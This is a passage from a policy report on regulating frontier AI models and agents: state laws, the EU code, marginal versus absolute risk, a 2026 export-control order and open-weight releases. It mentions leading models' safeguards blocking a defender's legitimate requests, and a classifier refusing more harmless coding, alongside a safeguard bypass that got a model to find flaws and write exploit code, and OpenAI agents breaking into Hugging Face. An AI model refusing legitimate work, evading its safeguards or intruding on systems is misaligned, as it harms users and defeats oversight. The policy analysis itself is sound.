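Other researchers also need a way to check the evidence. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Anthropic shared information with authorities and industry partners, but its public report contains no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that outsiders could compare with their own records. Hunt.io and Diachenko published server addresses. If publishing the evidence would expose victims or help attackers, an independent team could examine it confidentially and confirm the main findings.

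## Whether access rules need revising

Most rules on advanced AI apply when a developer trains or releases a model. An agent can become more dangerous later if somebody gives the same model better tools, a larger budget or further training. Whether the rules need revising therefore depends mainly on whether they require anyone to retest the model after such changes.

### What current rules attach to

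California and New York have laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. California's is SB 53, and New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. Rules like these can apply to the model, the developer, the release or the user, but none of these options covers everything.

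| The rule attaches to | Example | What can fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Tools and computing power that users add when they run the model |
| The developer | The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A small company that retrains somebody else's open-weight model |
| The release | SB 53 requires a report on each new or "substantially modified" model | Better agent software for a model already in use |
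| The user | AI companies vet security professionals | Anyone with a stolen account or an open-weight model |

According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53's compute threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A new scaffold adds nothing to that total. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified model (Goodwin, 2025). A developer could argue that a new terminal and a larger token budget do not make a model "substantially modified" if its weights are unchanged.

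SB 53 also applies to models that stay inside the company. DLA Piper (2025) notes that a developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, which is slow when open-weight models catch up within four to seven months.

The RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An incident report can show that an agent has become more dangerous, but only after something has gone wrong.

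The EU code covers agents more directly. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask providers to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can foresee them. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission says come from a small number of providers. Those who sign agree to do the following:

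- They test models with methods that match the abilities of likely attackers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning among the examples.
- They leave a safety margin for gains that come after the test, and for tests that underestimate the model.
- They update their report to the EU's AI Office if further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do.
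- They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities and tools have not changed.

A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before customers get the change, but if somebody else builds a better scaffold, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it to finish the assessment. The European Commission can enforce the underlying law by demanding information, access to models or recalls. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these powers start on 2 August 2026, and a year later for models released before August 2025.

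Companies' own frameworks vary more. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested versions it had fine-tuned for harmful tasks. Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, according to *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations. One company may therefore publish weights that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### When a released model improves

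A model can improve a lot through further training, without a new base model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. It also solved 105 of the 869 exploit tasks in ExploitGym within a two-hour limit, up from 29.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August. A group that had downloaded the June weights could in principle have made similar cybersecurity gains by training them further, though it would have needed a lot of computing power and training material. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it had agents build some of them. An assessment of GLM-5.2 that ignored further training would have badly underestimated how capable those weights could become within two months.

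SB 53's wording would probably cover a new version like this if the developer announced it. A private group that retrained its own copy and told nobody would be much harder to catch. The EU code has a similar weakness, because its last resort is to withdraw or recall a model, which doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

The American state laws therefore need clearer wording about tools and scaffolds. The EU code already has most of this wording, but it places the duties on a provider who often cannot see or reverse what happens to open weights.

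### Marginal and absolute risk

Rules also need a standard for how much risk is too much. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that analysts should judge a release by its marginal risk. If anyone can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking one more model gives up its benefits and prevents little harm.

Critics reply that small steps add up:

**absolute risk after n releases = starting risk + sum of the n marginal risks**

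Suppose 500 people a year attempt a serious attack and 2% succeed with existing tools, so 10 attacks succeed. A regulator allows any release that adds no more than 1 percentage point to the success rate. Twelve models are released in turn, and each adds 0.8 points, or four successful attacks a year. All twelve pass, but the success rate is now 11.6%, and there are 58 successful attacks a year. A fixed ceiling of 5% on the success rate would have allowed the first three releases and stopped the fourth.

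The ceiling fails in a different situation, when a model nearly as dangerous is already public. Suppose a developer outside the regulator's reach has published a model that gives attackers an 8% success rate, and a domestic company wants to release one that would raise it to 8.2%. The ceiling would block the second model, and blocking it would prevent one attack a year and leave customers with less choice.

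Agents add a problem that neither side of this dispute discusses much. If a new scaffold raises the success rate with the first model from 8% to 15%, attacks increase by 35 a year even though no new model has been released. The success rate with the domestic model might now be 15.3%, so that model's marginal risk would have hardly changed.

Marginal risk seems the better guide for a decision about one model because it measures what that decision changes, while absolute risk is better for setting rules that bind every developer and for spending on defence. A regulator could track both by comparing each release with the best existing model and with a baseline from a fixed year.

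The EU code already mixes absolute and relative standards. It asks providers to define risk tiers by what a model can do, which is an absolute standard. But it exempts them from protecting a model's weights against theft if a more capable open-weight model exists. This makes sense, since a thief could download the better model instead. The exemption is harder to apply when neither model is better at everything. For example, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 at finding known flaws but not at exploiting them.

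### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

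Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

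The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

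If those tests are right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though, and the government has not published its reasoning. Officials may have worried more about what else the method might unlock than about these particular flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

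The order was badly matched to the problem, because a way around the safeguards works as well for American criminals as for foreign ones, and most foreign users are not criminals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on nationality. Such controls would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June, but would not have fixed the safeguards.

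Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order by presenting Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who made this argument but also noted that attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s mostly failed. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

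The case for such a process is strong, because Anthropic was not the only company affected. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system that officials deny having and whose rules they seem to make up as they go.

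Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The Amazon method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials could use a scale like this to check how serious a bypass is before they shut down a model, though companies should not be the only ones scoring bypasses.

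### Z.ai's delay and its licence

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over the model once it released the weights. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights came out on 25 August, three days earlier than expected.

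Two weeks is enough to find some problems, but it gives defenders little chance to repair their systems. If finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix takes 135 days, as in the earlier example, an 11-day delay covers about 8% of that time. The safeguards were also still weak after the delay, as Anthropic's researchers later showed by getting round them with simple techniques.

The licence resembles the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with software, but Z.ai added one condition. A company that sells access to the model for others to run or fine-tune must first pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates together have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

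This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which already have the staff and systems to monitor customers. A smaller host can offer the same model without a review, and a criminal can run it privately without one. Licences are also hard to enforce. The Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that people used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

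By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3, and other developers had published compressed versions that need less hardware. If Z.ai had discovered a serious problem that day, it could only have warned people.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had completed no exploits in government tests. Later results have weakened that argument. GLM-5.3 produced working Firefox exploits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

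### What people gain from open weights

Any new restriction has to be weighed against the uses it would prevent. Researchers can study and change an open-weight model in ways that no API allows. Hossain and colleagues, for example, needed the weights of the models they attacked to test whether safeguards survive tampering. A hospital or law firm can also run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an AI company.

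Open models also put pressure on prices. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The wider economic benefit is hard to measure. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but it found few studies of open-weight models.

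The June order strengthened the argument for not depending on a single supplier. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost access within hours, while those that ran an open-weight model on their own servers could carry on. Kahn writes that the order made customers look for fallbacks, especially in Europe. However, many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and American businesses worry that using them could hurt their reputation and that the models could later be banned. Amazon's Ergo is now an American alternative, though a weaker one.

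Defenders sometimes need open models too. In July, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards on the leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, so it used the open model GLM-5.2, Axios reports. Vetted access could have solved this if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Even the fastest tier of Anthropic's current programme aims for a decision in two days, which is too slow during an attack.

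Z.ai makes a similar argument for releasing GLM-5.3. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But Z.ai could do this without publishing the weights, by running the model itself and sending the maintainers a list of flaws.

Most of these benefits do not require a model that is unusually good at attacks. A law firm that wants privacy, for example, has no use for browser exploits. Developers could therefore keep most of the value of openness by removing or delaying a few dangerous skills, if they can find a way to make the removal last. Incident responders would lose the most, because they need a model that understands attacks.

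### Testing with strong agents before release

Under this proposal, developers would test a model with the best tools, scaffold and budget that a plausible attacker could assemble. They would also fine-tune open-weight models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Much of this is already in the EU code, but American state laws could be more explicit about it.

The computing for these evaluations is affordable. Testing four scaffolds on five cyber ranges, with ten runs of each combination, would take 200 runs. At $85 each, the amount AISI paid for a long run with Claude Opus 4.5, the runs would cost $17,000. Expert staff and new test networks cost far more, and the testing can delay a release.

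A weak test can lead a developer to the wrong decision. Wei and colleagues improved an agent from 58% to more than 81%. A developer with a limit of 70% would have approved that agent after an ordinary test but rejected it after a stronger one.

Nobody can test future scaffolds, but developers could base their safety margin on how much capability earlier models gained in the year after release, with a larger margin for open weights. Evaluators also need to agree on what counts as a serious effort to elicit a model's capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has called for shared tools and norms for elicitation. Without them, two developers could report very different results for equally capable models.

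### Re-testing when scaffolds improve

A safety margin eventually runs out, so old models need retesting. A regulator could require this on fixed dates or whenever a new scaffold raises scores on a standard set of tasks by an agreed amount. The second trigger suits agents better because their improvements do not follow a schedule.

The number of model-scaffold pairs to test grows quickly. A developer with eight models in use and five common scaffolds has 40 pairs, and each new scaffold adds eight. The EU code allows lighter tests at such trigger points, with a full assessment only if the results are worrying, which keeps the workload reasonable.

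Re-testing open-weight models is useful even though the developer can't withdraw them. After a bad result, hosting companies could add monitoring or remove the model, network owners could speed up repairs, and the developer could hold back its next release. Developers have little reason to publish bad news about an old model, so a public institute should probably re-test the most widely used open-weight models.

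### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can first offer a model through an API, watch how people misuse it and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable. The EU code lists this as one possible safety measure. The Centre for Future Generations suggests more stages for the riskiest models, such as letting only verified researchers download the weights, as medical databases do with patient data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

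Staged release costs money because the developer has to run servers, check applicants and support researchers. It also delays the people who gain most from full access. And one leak can end a restricted stage, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

A sandbox avoids that risk because the weights stay with the developer. Even a stage that ends early can reveal a problem before the final release. Staging would work better if each step depended on evidence instead of a date. Z.ai could have said in August which results would make it wait longer than two weeks.

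### Identity checks for high-risk agent use

Providers could ask for proof of identity only when an agent's task becomes risky, such as when a user asks it to attack a live network. Only a small group of users would then face checks. Vetted access tiers for security professionals already work roughly like this.

Users would have to hand over documents that thieves might steal, and some honest people would fail the checks. Criminals could also switch to an open-weight model or use someone else's account. The lone operator in Unit 42's investigation appears to have moved to DeepSeek after meeting stricter controls elsewhere.

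Even so, the checks would keep criminals away from the strongest models as long as open models remain weaker. Large hosts could apply similar checks to open-weight models on their servers. The checks should cover the task as well as the person. For example, a provider could ask a contractor for a signed authorisation from the hospital.

### Controls on tools

A regulator can also restrict what an agent can reach instead of restricting the model. In biology, this includes limiting access to the most dangerous design tools and checking DNA orders. On a company's network, it mostly means limiting the permissions of the accounts that agents use.

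Controls impose fees, paperwork and waiting on suppliers and legitimate users. Their main weakness is that a person can run an open-weight agent and free tools privately, although that person may still need DNA from a supplier. Controls are likely to help less against hacking, because an attacker usually needs only a computer and a connection to the victim.

### Restrictions that expire

A developer or government could restrict access to a dangerous ability for a fixed period and then lift the restriction unless new evidence justified extending it. The period would give defenders a head start, and it could end early if an open-weight model gained the same ability.

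Researchers and smaller companies would lose access in the meantime, and the developer would lose sales. Opponents may also doubt that officials would ever let a restriction lapse. The best protection against an indefinite restriction is to require a written reason, supporting evidence and an end date from the start, and to make whoever wants an extension prove it is needed. The June order had no published evidence or end date, so customers could not tell whether to wait or change suppliers.

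The restricted-access period could also end before defenders are ready. Regulators could tie the end date to the share of important systems that have been patched, but slow organisations could then delay access for everyone else. A fixed limit of perhaps six months, with one possible extension, would be easier to enforce. The provider of a closed model could restore the restriction if attacks increased, but open weights can only be restricted before release.
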